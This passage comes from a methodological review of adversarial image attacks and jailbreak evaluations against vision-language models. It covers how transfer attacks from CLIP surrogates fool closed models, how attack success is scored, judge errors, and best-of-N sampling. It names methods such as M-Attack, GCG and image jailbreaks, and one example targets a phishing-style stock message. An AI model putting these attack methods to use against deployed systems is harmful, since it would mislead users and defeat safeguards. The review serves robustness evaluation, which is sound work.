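Outsiders can fill in only the first two columns for closed models, but they can try a better attack, which often changes the result substantially. Using the same three CLIP encoders as surrogates, Nie and colleagues achieved an ASR of 77.2% on GPT-5.4 with O-Attack, compared with 29.1% for M-Attack. An evaluator who had only M-Attack would have reported that the model resisted about seven attacks in ten. AttackVLM, a method from 2023, reaches at most 3% on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, while M-Attack-V2 succeeds in most attempts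 on both.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

An attack maximises similarity on the surrogates, but the evaluator wants it to work on another model. Some changes to a picture affect nearly every encoder because they resemble parts of the target, while others exploit peculiarities of one network. As the attack continues, more of its gains can come from the second kind. It then overfits to the surrogates, much as a model can memorise its training examples, and the surrogate loss keeps improving while transfer stalls or gets worse.

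Dong and colleagues (2018) observed it with image classifiers. Without momentum, more iterations made their iterative attack transfer less well to other networks, while a version with momentum kept its success rate. FRA-Attack's success rate, by contrast, was still rising slightly at 500 iterations, but FRA-Attack has several safeguards against overfitting. When Yuan and colleagues removed momentum, average ASR fell from 60% to 38%. When they replaced the three encoders with a single one, ASR fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6. (The single-encoder results probably come from only 100 pairs, which is still enough to establish drops of this size.)

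The convergence test for white-box attacks, doubling the iterations until the result stops changing, needs adjusting for transfer attacks. When the loss on the surrogates flattens, transfer may not have peaked yet, or it may have peaked long before. An evaluator can choose the number of iterations by testing on open models that aren't among the surrogates.

Step size also works differently here. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, M-Attack succeeded in 46% of attempts with steps of 0.25 brightness levels and in 87% with steps of one level. Even the small steps have a reach of 75 levels over 300 iterations, far more than the budget of 16. But if successive gradients are unrelated, a pixel value wanders back and forth, and its typical distance from the start is roughly

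α√N = 0.25 × √300 ≈ 4 levels

compared with 17 for steps of one level. M-Attack-V2, whose averaged gradients agree better from one iteration to the next, reached 90% even with the small steps.

### What makes closed models hard to compare

The choice of surrogate models may be the largest problem. Zhao and colleagues tested pairs of open encoders with the same patch size and measured the attack success rate on three closed models.

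| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Two DINOv2 encoders, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |

In the first row, Claude 3.7 appears nearly immune and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly defenceless, but with 32-pixel patches, Gemini appears more robust than Claude. Perhaps the larger patches are closer to how Claude 3.7 processes images, but outsiders can't check this. Using a mixture of encoders makes the comparison fairer, though it can't guarantee that every target has an equally good surrogate.

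Outsiders also can't see all the processing a picture goes through between upload and encoder. Zhao and colleagues compressed the altered pictures as JPEGs at quality 75 before sending them. M-Attack-V2's success rate fell from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5 Pro but barely changed on GPT-4o (99% to 97%) and Claude 3.7 (67% to 68%). If one provider compresses or shrinks images more than another, its model will look more robust in a transfer test.

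It can also be unclear which model an attack was tested on. Providers update their models, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and a product name may refer to different weights a month later. A dated version name helps, but it doesn't rule out changes to the image processing or to filters around the model.

Repeated measurements can also disagree. In different experiments in the same paper, each using 100 pairs and the same stated settings, M-Attack-V2's ASR on GPT-6 Luna is 58%, 72% and 76%. On 1,000 pairs, it was 61%. Zhao and colleagues queried the newer models with default sampling, so the answers vary from one call to the next. Regenerated attack images or an update by the provider could also have contributed to the differences.

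Refusals can make an attack's score too low or too high. If a model refuses to describe a picture of a person, the judge finds no mention of the target and records a failed attack, although the model may only have a strict policy on people. If the model also refuses to describe the target picture, the judge compares two refusals and may rate them as similar. Evaluators should count refusals separately and also send the unaltered source pictures to measure how often the judge reports a success without any attack.

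Yuan and colleagues' results for Gemma 3, an open model, show why this control matters. At a threshold of 0.3, 54% of AttackVLM's attempts on Gemma 3 counted as successes, compared with 3% to 11% on the other eleven models. Since AttackVLM rarely succeeds on the others, most of its successes on Gemma 3 probably have little to do with the attack.

Switching on step-by-step reasoning seems to matter less than might be expected. It changed FRA-Attack's ASR by less than three points on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues think the attack corrupts the model's perception before reasoning starts.

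### Which rankings survive?

The best-supported ranking separates the GPT-6 models from Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Zhao and colleagues tested these models on 1,000 pairs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. AnyAttack is an older method that trains a network to generate the adversarial noise.

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
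| AnyAttack | 22% | 23% | 29% | 27% | 39% |
| M-Attack | 28% | 26% | 32% | 72% | 87% |
| FOA-Attack | 36% | 33% | 24% | 78% | 91% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 53% | 52% | 61% | 88% | 97% |

Under the three stronger attacks, the gap between the two groups is at least 27 points, far larger than sampling error. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is among the easier targets, with an ASR of 85% to 97% under the same three attacks on 100 pairs. The order within the GPT-6 family changes with the attack, since Luna is the easiest of the three to fool under M-Attack-V2 but the hardest under FOA-Attack.

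Even the large gap is partly due to the choice of surrogates. When Zhao and colleagues added two surrogates that aren't CLIP encoders, M-Attack-V2's success on the GPT-6 models rose by 7 to 14 points. The GPT-6 models may have an image encoder that is less like CLIP, which would make them harder to attack with CLIP surrogates but no more robust to a direct attack.

Comparisons between Claude and Gemini are much less stable. Yuan and colleagues report that FOA-Attack succeeded about equally often on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (49.2%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (47.5%). *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports success rates of 13% on Claude and 54% on Gemini for the same attack, with reasoning switched on for both models. A stricter success threshold would lower both figures, so it can't easily explain why only Claude's fell. The paper's own attack, which uses an open model's responses as a guide,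 succeeded 60% of the time on Claude and 57% on Gemini.

Stronger attacks tend to shrink the differences between closed models. Nie and colleagues' results with M-Attack range from 29.1% on GPT-5.4 to 42.8% on Claude 4.6, a gap of about 14 points. With O-Attack the order is the same, but the gap is only four points. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports a similar pattern for untargeted attacks computed on ALBEF. Claude 3.5 seemed six points more robust than GPT-4o until an attack designed to correct for the surrogate's peculiarities brought both to about 67.5%.

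Ren and colleagues computed attacks on ALBEF alone and concluded that GPT-5 models are more robust than GPT-4.1 models. They tested the small versions, Nano and Mini, and the result may well hold for that attack. But M-Attack-V2, which uses four CLIP encoders, succeeded in 96% to 100% of attempts on the full GPT-5 and in 99% on the older GPT-4o. Showing that the newer generation is more robust in general would require attacks computed on at least several different surrogates, and preferably a direct attack, which only the provider can run.

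## What counts as success when the attack seeks a wrong or chosen answer?

The success rates reported for closed models depend on whether the evaluator requires a similarity to the target of 0.3 or 0.5. Studies of open models may count an attack as successful only if the model outputs the attacker's exact text, or they may count any wrong answer. The same attacked images can therefore give very different success rates under different criteria.

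### One caption, five verdicts

Suppose a photograph shows a dog running along a beach, and the attacker wants the model to write the caption "A cat sleeps on a sofa". Under attack, the model writes "A cat runs along a beach". The table applies five common criteria to this caption, ordered roughly from strictest to loosest.

| Criterion | Success? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The target text appears exactly in the output | No | The wording differs |
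| The output means the same as the target | No | Only the animal matches |
| The output no longer matches the image | Yes | The photograph shows no cat |
| The CIDEr score falls below a threshold, such as 10 | Probably not | Most of the wording still matches the human captions |
| The CIDEr score falls at all | Yes | The word "dog" is missing |

The order is only approximate, because a score threshold can miss an obvious error. The last criterion has the opposite fault, since it would also count the correct caption "A puppy runs along a beach" as a success.

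The right criterion depends on what the attacker wants. A phishing link works only if every character is right, so exact matching suits that threat. Schlarmann and colleagues accept extra text around the link, which makes sense because a user can click on it wherever it appears. An attacker who wants to spread a false description doesn't need exact words, so exact matching would miss most of that attacker's successes.

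### Success rate out of what?

Take 100 images, of which a model labels 80 correctly before the attack and 20 after it. Its robust accuracy is 20%. Guan and colleagues compute the ASR only over the images that the model first got right, which gives

ASR = (80 − 20) / 80 = 75%

If every wrong answer after the attack counts, the ASR is 80 out of 100, or 80%. This second figure equals 100% minus the robust accuracy, and it includes images that the model got wrong before the attack.

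The calculation assumes that the 20 images still labelled correctly were all among the original 80. But altering an image can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. If 5 of the 20 were originally labelled wrongly, the attack succeeded on 65 of the 80 images, and the ASR is 81%. An evaluator therefore needs the result for each image, not just the two averages.

The choice of denominator affects the attack success rate (ASR). In Guan and colleagues' test on questions about images, VisualBERT's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 16.6%. They report an ASR of 76.5%, but counting every wrong answer as a success would have given 83.4%.

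Suppose a second model labels 40 of the 100 images correctly before the attack and 15 after it. Its robust accuracy is 15%, lower than the first model's 20%. But its ASR over the images it first got right is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, compared with 75% for the first model. Someone who looked only at the ASR would call the second model more robust, although it gives fewer right answers both with and without the attack. One likely reason is that a weak model gets only the easy images right, and these may also be the hardest to attack successfully.

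The drop in percentage points favours weak models even more, since a model can't lose more accuracy than it started with. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used this drop to compare two open models on 500 questions from VQAv2. The results at 16/255 were as follows.

| Model | No attack | Under attack | Drop in points | Share of accuracy lost |
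|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.4% | 76.8% | 10.6 | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42.8% | 36.2% | 6.6 | 15% |

Llama's accuracy fell by fewer points than LLaVA's but by a larger share, and LLaVA still answered more than twice as many questions correctly. Llama's accuracy without an attack was also far below the 75.2% that Meta, its developer, reports. Fox and colleagues think the main cause was their setup, including details such as the prompt format. They argue that the low starting point matters less because they compare relative changes, but a faulty setup leaves a model with fewer correct answers that an attack could change.

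### Scores that count matching words

CIDEr compares sequences of one to four words with those in the human captions. "A dog runs along a beach" contains 18 such sequences, and replacing "dog" with either "cat" or "puppy" changes the same seven. If no human caption mentions a puppy, the correct "puppy" caption loses as many matches as the wrong "cat" caption.

A fall in CIDEr therefore reflects both errors and harmless rewording. Synonyms can't plausibly explain why undefended LLaVA's score falls almost to zero, but they could explain a good part of a five-point difference. The score also depends on the test sample, because the usual software calculates how rare each phrase is from the captions of the images under test. The same caption can score differently in a sample of 500 images and in the full dataset.

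VQA accuracy has a similar problem with synonyms. In its basic form, an answer that n of the ten annotators gave earns

credit = min(n/3, 1)

If eight annotators wrote "sofa" and two wrote "couch", a model that switches from "sofa" to "couch" under attack loses a third of its credit, although both answers are right. A model that switches to "It's a sofa by the window" may lose all of it, so an attack that only makes the answers longer can look serious.

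Looser matching causes the opposite error and makes a model look more robust than it is. Fox and colleagues also accept an answer if it contains an annotator's answer or forms part of one. Under this rule, "I do not know" could pass as a correct "no" because it contains those two letters.

A language model used as a judge can recognise synonyms and answers written as full sentences, and it can be very reliable for short answers. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), such a judge agreed with people on 99% of 300 answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. In all three disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, so its errors would slightly inflate an attack's success rate.

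### CLIP similarity as a score

Evaluators can also compare the model's answer with the target text by CLIP similarity, which is meant to reflect meaning instead of wording. This score is hard to interpret because unrelated sentences score well above zero. When Xie and colleagues gave five models unaltered pictures, the models' answers averaged 40 to 48 out of 100 against randomly chosen target texts.

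Attacks with the same CLIP similarity can also have very different success rates. Xie and colleagues tested AttackVLM with either the target caption or a generated image as its goal. For attacks on ViECap, SmallCap and UniDiffuser, the table shows CLIP similarity, averaged over five text encoders, and the success rate based on GPT-4's judgements.

| Model and attack version | CLIP, no attack | CLIP, under attack | Judged success |
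|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap, caption | 44.2 | 77.0 | 69.3% |
| ViECap, image | 44.2 | 75.4 | 76.6% |
| SmallCap, image | 48.1 | 65.8 | 47.1% |
| UniDiffuser, caption | 40.2 | 65.6 | 80.2% |

On ViECap, the caption version has a higher similarity but a lower success rate. The last two rows have almost the same similarity, but their success rates differ by 33 points.

CLIP scores are especially doubtful when the attack itself optimised CLIP similarity. Xie and colleagues' attack uses the encoders of one CLIP model, ViT-B/16, and their score uses five text encoders, including that model's. The circularity is only partial, because the attack alters a picture and the score applies to a sentence that another model wrote about it. The results also show no sign that the attack overfitted to this scorer, since ViT-B/16 did not show the largest gain over the unaltered pictures for any of the five attacked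 models.

However, all five scorers are CLIP models and may miss the same errors. If CLIP places "a cat on a beach" very close to "a dog on a beach", getting the animal wrong has little effect on either the attack's objective or the score. A scorer from a different family reduces this risk. *VALD* (2026), a paper on detecting attacked images, compares captions with human-written ones using Sentence-BERT, a text encoder trained to compare the meanings of sentences.

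### How two papers instruct their judges

Xie and colleagues wanted a success rate that was easier to understand than a CLIP score, so they had GPT-4 compare each answer with the target text and with another model's description of the original picture. GPT-4 gave 1 point if the answer was similar to the target, 0.5 if it matched neither text, and 0 if it was still similar to the original description. The attack success rate (ASR) was the average of these points.

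Two answers that miss the target thus count as much as one that hits it. Xie and colleagues also report a "fooled" rate, the share of answers that earned either 0.5 or 1, so the two kinds of success can be separated. For their own attack on LLaVA-7B, the ASR is 14.5% and the fooled rate 28.4%. With T for the share of full successes and F for the share of answers that match neither text,

T + F/2 = 14.5%

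T + F = 28.4%

which gives F = 27.8% and T = 0.6%. On this reading, the attacker almost never got the chosen meaning, and the 14.5% consists almost entirely of half points. The other results for LLaVA fit the same pattern. For all five attacks on both sizes of the model, the ASR is between 51% and 60% of the fooled rate, as it would be if nearly every fooled answer earned half a point.

The fooled rate also needs a baseline, which the paper doesn't give. Even without an attack, LLaVA may describe a picture differently from the model that wrote the reference description, and GPT-4 could then award half a point.

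In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) define targeted and untargeted success separately. They ask four open models for a one-sentence description of each picture, and a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, compares the descriptions. A targeted attack succeeds if the description of the altered picture is close in meaning to that of the target picture. An untargeted attack succeeds if the description of the altered picture differs in meaning from the model's description of the original.

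In the prompt for targeted attacks, the judge must answer "true" if both sentences describe the same main idea, object or action. In the prompt for untargeted attacks, the judge must decide whether they describe a different main idea, object or action. Because of the "or", a pair of sentences can meet both conditions. For example, "A dog runs along a beach" and "A dog sleeps on a sofa" have the same object but different actions. Both prompts therefore allow doubtful cases to count as successes.

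The untargeted test also compares two descriptions by the same model without checking either against the picture. If the first description is about the dog and the second is about the beach, both can be right, but the judge may still report a success. An evaluator could estimate how often this happens by replacing the attack with random noise of the same size and counting the successes the judge reports.

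Neither Xie and colleagues nor Zini and colleagues report how often their judge agrees with people.

### Thresholds and agreement with people

Many judges give a similarity score between 0 and 1, so the evaluator has to choose a threshold for success. On the scale used in *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), a score of 0.5 to 0.7 means that two descriptions have the same subject but differ in perspective or details. A score of 0.3 to 0.5 means only that they share a general theme, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 allows a shared theme to count as success.

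Papers that set a low similarity threshold can report high success rates for answers that are not very similar to the target. In *DarkLLM* (2026), M-Attack succeeds in 42% of attempts on Gemini 3 Flash, with an average similarity of 0.17. If both figures come from the same scores, the successful answers averaged at most about 0.4 (0.17/0.42, which assumes all the others scored zero), so the threshold can't be much higher than that.

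A fixed threshold is also stricter with some judges than with others. Suppose an improvement to an attack raises an answer's score from 0.45 to 0.55, which turns a failure into a success at a threshold of 0.5. A more lenient judge that scores everything 0.1 higher would give 0.55 and 0.65, so the attack would have succeeded even before the improvement. *Beyond Random Starts* reports this effect for a method that gives transfer attacks better starting points. Two judges, Qwen-3.8-27B and GPT 6.1 Terra, scored the same answers. The average score rose equally under both, but the ASR rose less under the more lenient one because most answers had already passed. The paper therefore also plots the gain in ASR over a range of thresholds, which is the best way to show how much the gain depends on the threshold.

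Some judge prompts include criteria that have little to do with accuracy. The caption judge in *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026) also scores how confident a caption sounds, and gives lower marks for words such as "maybe". A model then loses points for sensibly hedging about a blurred picture but gets full marks for tone when it makes a confident mistake.

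The evidence that judges agree with people is much weaker for graded scores than for right-or-wrong verdicts. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), language models rated how well sentences fitted an image or text and whether they were grammatical. Their ratings exactly matched the average of two graduate students' ratings in only 35% to 70% of cases, but were within one point in 85% to 100%. A one-point difference can move an answer across a threshold. These figures are a rough indication at best, because the sample had only 20 items and none were captions of attacked images.

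*VisInject* (2026) scores damage to the answer separately from insertion of the attacker's text, which avoids the problem of half points. It compares its judge, a DeepSeek model, with labels it describes as human, but another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced them. DeepSeek rated the damage one level lower than Claude on about 30% of pairs, and never reported an insertion where Claude found none. The two models largely agree about insertions, but they could make the same mistakes. The judge's prompt also identifies which answer comes from the attacked image, which may bias the judge towards finding damage.

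### When a targeted attack fails

A model can resist a targeted attack and still answer incorrectly. Zini and colleagues call the open model Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks, which succeeded in 1.6% to 2.0% of attempts, but untargeted attacks on the same model succeeded in 93% to 97%. An attacker would almost always fail to make Phi describe a tank as an ambulance, but would probably succeed in stopping it from recognising the tank.

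Even the 2% may have little to do with the attack. Zini and colleagues paired random ImageNet pictures, and about 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. If the pictures were spread evenly over the classes, about 1.4% of pairs would show dogs in both pictures, and the judge could count those pairs as successes without any attack.

Schlarmann and colleagues' results for TeCoA also show that a model can resist targeted attacks and still answer badly. At 2/255, every targeted attack on LLaVA with a TeCoA encoder failed, but an untargeted attack lowered the COCO score of the version trained at that budget from 98.4 to 44.2. Even without an attack, this version wrote worse captions than LLaVA with the original encoder and did worse on POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in a picture. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and invented objects, was 75.9, compared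 with 84.5 for the original.

Targeted attacks can also spoil a caption without producing the target text. In one of Schlarmann and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a skier in a red jacket was attacked at 4/255 to make LLaVA tell the user to sell their stocks. With both TeCoA and FARE, each trained at 4/255, LLaVA described the skier correctly before the attack and described someone standing in front of a computer screen afterwards. Both attempts count as failures because the text about stocks didn't appear. In many of their other examples, the captions stayed close to the originals. They report no caption scores for the targeted attacks, so it is unclear how common such errors were.

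### Which numbers belong together?

For an untargeted attack, a paper should report the number of images, the score without an attack, and the robust score on the same images. If it also reports an attack success rate, it should state the denominator. For a targeted attack, it should report the share of answers that met the target and the share that described the image correctly, for both the attacked and the unaltered images.

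When a language model judges the answers, the paper should give the judge's exact version, prompt and threshold. It should also report the judge's agreement with human raters on a random sample that includes answers to attacked images. Publishing the answers is even more useful, because other researchers can then apply a different criterion without repeating the attack.

There is still a good case for a single headline number. A reader comparing twenty models can't weigh five measures for each, and authors who can choose among five measures can emphasise whichever favours their method. For captioning, classification and questions about images, the best choice is the robust score over all test images under an untargeted attack. Unlike with the ASR or the drop in points, a model can't improve this score by being wrong before the attack. Its main weakness is that a low value may come from a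 poor model or a strong attack, so papers should report the clean score next to it.

In a test of phishing links, the attacker needs one particular text, so the main result should be the share of attempts in which that text appeared, rather than the robust score.

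## What counts as success when the attack seeks harmful content?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. For a VLM, this is often an altered image sent with a harmful request. The attacker usually doesn't need any particular wording, and there is no correct caption to compare the output with, so the evaluator has to judge whether each answer is harmful rather than search for a fixed text.

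The evaluator starts from a concept, such as harm, and turns it into a criterion, for instance that the answer would help someone commit a crime. A judge applies this criterion to each answer. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the judge reports a success. Two evaluators can make different choices at each of these steps and still call the result an ASR.

Success is hard to define because a model can comply with a request without doing any harm, for example by giving instructions that wouldn't work. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, therefore separate compliance with the instruction from harmful consequences. Their criterion depends on the request. For weapons and hacking, an answer that gives steps counts even if the steps would fail, but a fake news story has to be plausible enough to cause harm. Other studies count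 toxic language, which is a different concept because it excludes an accurate, polite guide to a crime and includes insults that don't help anyone commit one.

### Comparing like with like

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a clinical trial. Researchers follow a few hundred patients in a trial to estimate how well a treatment works for patients in general. Similarly, they can test an attack on 100 harmful requests to estimate how likely it is to succeed on requests of that kind.

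Comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful under two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing. Two-year survival under a new medical treatment, for example, shouldn't be compared with three-year survival under the old one. The second is measurement validity, which requires that each ASR accurately measure its underlying probability.

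To state what an ASR estimates, they define a threat model with three parts:

- A success criterion, which determines for every request and answer whether the answer counts as a success.
- A distribution of goals, which describes the harmful requests the attacker might make.
- The conditions, which cover the attacker's knowledge, resources and limits. For an image attack, these include the perturbation budget.

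Evaluators can't test every request or apply the criterion perfectly, so they use a list of prompts to represent the distribution of requests and a judge to approximate the criterion.

A poor list of prompts can invalidate a result before any attack begins. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues (2024) had written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. In the original study, models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. But some prompts were questions about legal adult websites, which a model could answer without breaking any policy. Of the ten prompts about political activities, one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Chu and colleagues reported an attack success rate of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category, which is only weak evidence that the models broke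 the policy.

Comparisons between categories have a related problem. If a model fails more often on requests about hacking than on requests about fraud, the hacking prompts may have been easier to comply with. The comparison is meaningful if both sets of prompts are representative samples of what real users ask.

### One attempt or fifty?

Suppose an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is

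1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The single-try rate of 2% and the best-of-50 rate of 64% describe the same attack on the same model. The best-of-50 rate is more relevant to an attacker who can retry freely, and the single-try rate to one who gets only one chance. Comparing one method's best-of-50 rate with another's single-try rate would make the first method look 32 times as effective even if the two methods were identical.

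Chouldechova and colleagues found such a comparison in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open language model from Meta. GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, had an ASR of 31%. Huang and colleagues' own method, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, had an ASR of 89%. But they sampled one answer per prompt for GCG and 392 for their own method (eight under each of 49 settings), then used a scoring model to select the most promising of the 392. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

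To find out how much the extra attempts had contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts under each setting. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on a single try, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 attempts.

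As with restarts of an image attack, an evaluator therefore needs the success rate for each prompt, not just the average single-try rate, to calculate the best-of-49 rate.

Repeated sampling without any jailbreak is also a strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, unaltered and at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of the prompts. In Chu and colleagues' study, the best of the 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and many of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference means little. Still, a new method that gets 50 attempts should have to outperform sending the unaltered prompt 50 times.

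If an evaluator tries several altered pictures, random starts or wordings of the request in an image attack, each one counts as an attempt. The ASR also depends on whether the attacker must use the same picture for every request. If three pictures each succeed on a different third of the requests, any one of them has an ASR of 33%, but letting the attacker choose a picture for each request raises it to 100%.

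### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can miss harmful answers and can flag harmless ones. Write TPR (true positive rate) for the share of harmful answers it recognises, FPR (false positive rate) for the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, and α for the true probability of success. For a single attempt per prompt, the expected result is

ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and a judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. The judge reports a rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other. This would happen if the judge flagged 76% of the first model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% for the second model. Equal accuracy on both models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

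False positives matter most for well-defended models. If the true attack success rate is 1%, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% produces a measured rate of about 6%, and about five of every six reported successes are false. Repeated attempts make this worse. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, independently each time, a model that refuses all 50 attempts still has a 39% chance of being counted as broken.

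Judges make different errors on different models. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the same attack on two Claude models with two judges. The ASR was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT, so the two judges ranked the models in opposite orders. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues (2024) found that measured success falls when models write longer answers. Adding text to a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's error rate changes with length.

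The type of attack can also affect the judge's accuracy. Lingrui Mei and colleagues (2024) found that common judges count some made-up answers as successful jailbreaks. An attack that confuses the model with meaningless characters may produce more of these answers, which would raise the ASR without producing more harmful content.

### Eight judges and the same answers

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its failures. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judging model. In many papers, success therefore depends on the categories in a classifier's training data or on a judge prompt written for another study.

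They also measured how much this choice matters. They attacked Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with 520 harmful requests each, once with GCG and once with a method that removes the model's internal signal for refusing. Eight judges each rated all 2,080 answers. The paper's first author labelled the 1,040 GCG answers as a reference and found 48 successes. The table compares four of the judges with these labels, and the ASR is calculated from the error counts.

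| Judge | Successes missed (of 48) | Other answers counted (of 992) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.6% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation, a content filter | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation comes closest to the human ASR but makes the most errors. It misses almost three quarters of the successes, but its false positives roughly offset them in the total. A plausible overall rate therefore doesn't show that a judge works, and the evaluator has to check its labels on individual answers. On that measure, the best of the eight judges is GPT-4o with a prompt that states the criteria and asks for a yes-or-no verdict. Its kappa against the human labels is 0.81, compared with 0.21 for OpenAI Moderation.

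The choice of judge also changed which model looked weaker. By the human labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of those to Llama-3, a small difference. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, mainly because it missed 14 of Llama-3's answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. It rates each answer without seeing the request, and 32 of the 34 Llama-3 answers it wrongly flagged appear to be refusals, flagged because they named what Llama-3 was refusing to help with, mostly bombs or other weapons.

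The threshold for success can matter as much as the judge. One judge rated answers from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

The human labels come from one person, who wrote the criterion after a trial round, so another annotator might have disagreed with some of them. The study also covers only text. In an image jailbreak, the request may refer to something in the picture, so a judge given only the text may not be able to identify what the answer is helping with.

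### How often does the model fail without an attack?

Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether robust encoders protect LLaVA-1.5 against an image jailbreak by Qi and colleagues (2023). They made one adversarial image for each model and attack budget, and combined each image with 40 harmful prompts. The table shows how many prompts led to harmful output. The TeCoA and FARE encoders were trained with a budget of 4/255.

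| Budget | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

The undefended model already gave harmful output on 12 prompts with an ordinary picture. The attack at 16/255 added 12 more with the original encoder and none with TeCoA. Without the first row, a reader would conclude that the attack succeeds on 60% of prompts with the original encoder and 35% with TeCoA. The 14 harmful outputs that remain with TeCoA are still a safety problem, but an encoder that resists altered pictures can't be expected to solve it.

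Subtracting the totals can hide changes in individual prompts. TeCoA's total was again 14 at 32/255, but harmful outputs attacking people's identity fell from three to two, while those spreading disinformation rose from eight to nine. An evaluator should therefore compare results prompt by prompt and count the requests the model refused before the attack and answered after it. Testing random noise of the same size would also be useful, because a picture altered by 64 brightness levels might change the model's behaviour without any optimisation.

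Results also differ widely between categories, which the total doesn't show. At 64/255, the attack produced identity-based abuse on 10 of 11 prompts with TeCoA, 9 with FARE and all 11 with the original encoder. But on the 13 prompts about crime, it succeeded once with TeCoA, twice with FARE and nine times with the original encoder. One possible reason is that Qi and colleagues optimise the picture to make a small set of hateful sentences more probable. An attack optimised for instructions on committing crimes might do better against the robust encoders in that category.

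Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that both robust encoders help against jailbreaks even at budgets far above 4/255. They call their test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, since research on jailbreaks was still developing. Each column also depends on a single picture per budget, so one weak run of the attack could make a model look safe on all 40 prompts.

### White-box tests up to 128/255

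Malik and colleagues ran the same kind of attack in 2026 with budgets of up to 128/255 and about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection meant to provoke toxic text. The Detoxify classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring above 0.5 counted as toxic. The table gives the number of toxic answers.

| Encoder in LLaVA | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
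| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, LLaVA also trained on attacked images | 196 | 252 | 261 |

The two models with AdvXLCLIP-L gave the fewest toxic answers at every budget, and Malik and colleagues conclude that these models are the most robust. But the table has no row for unaltered pictures. Prompts chosen to provoke toxic text will probably sometimes succeed without an attack, and the five models may differ in how often this happens. Part of the gap between 573 and 196 could therefore have existed before the attack.

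The counts for the original encoder also fail the monotonicity check, because the attack did less damage at 64/255 than at 16/255. Reusing the most damaging picture at the larger budgets would give at least 573 in all three columns.

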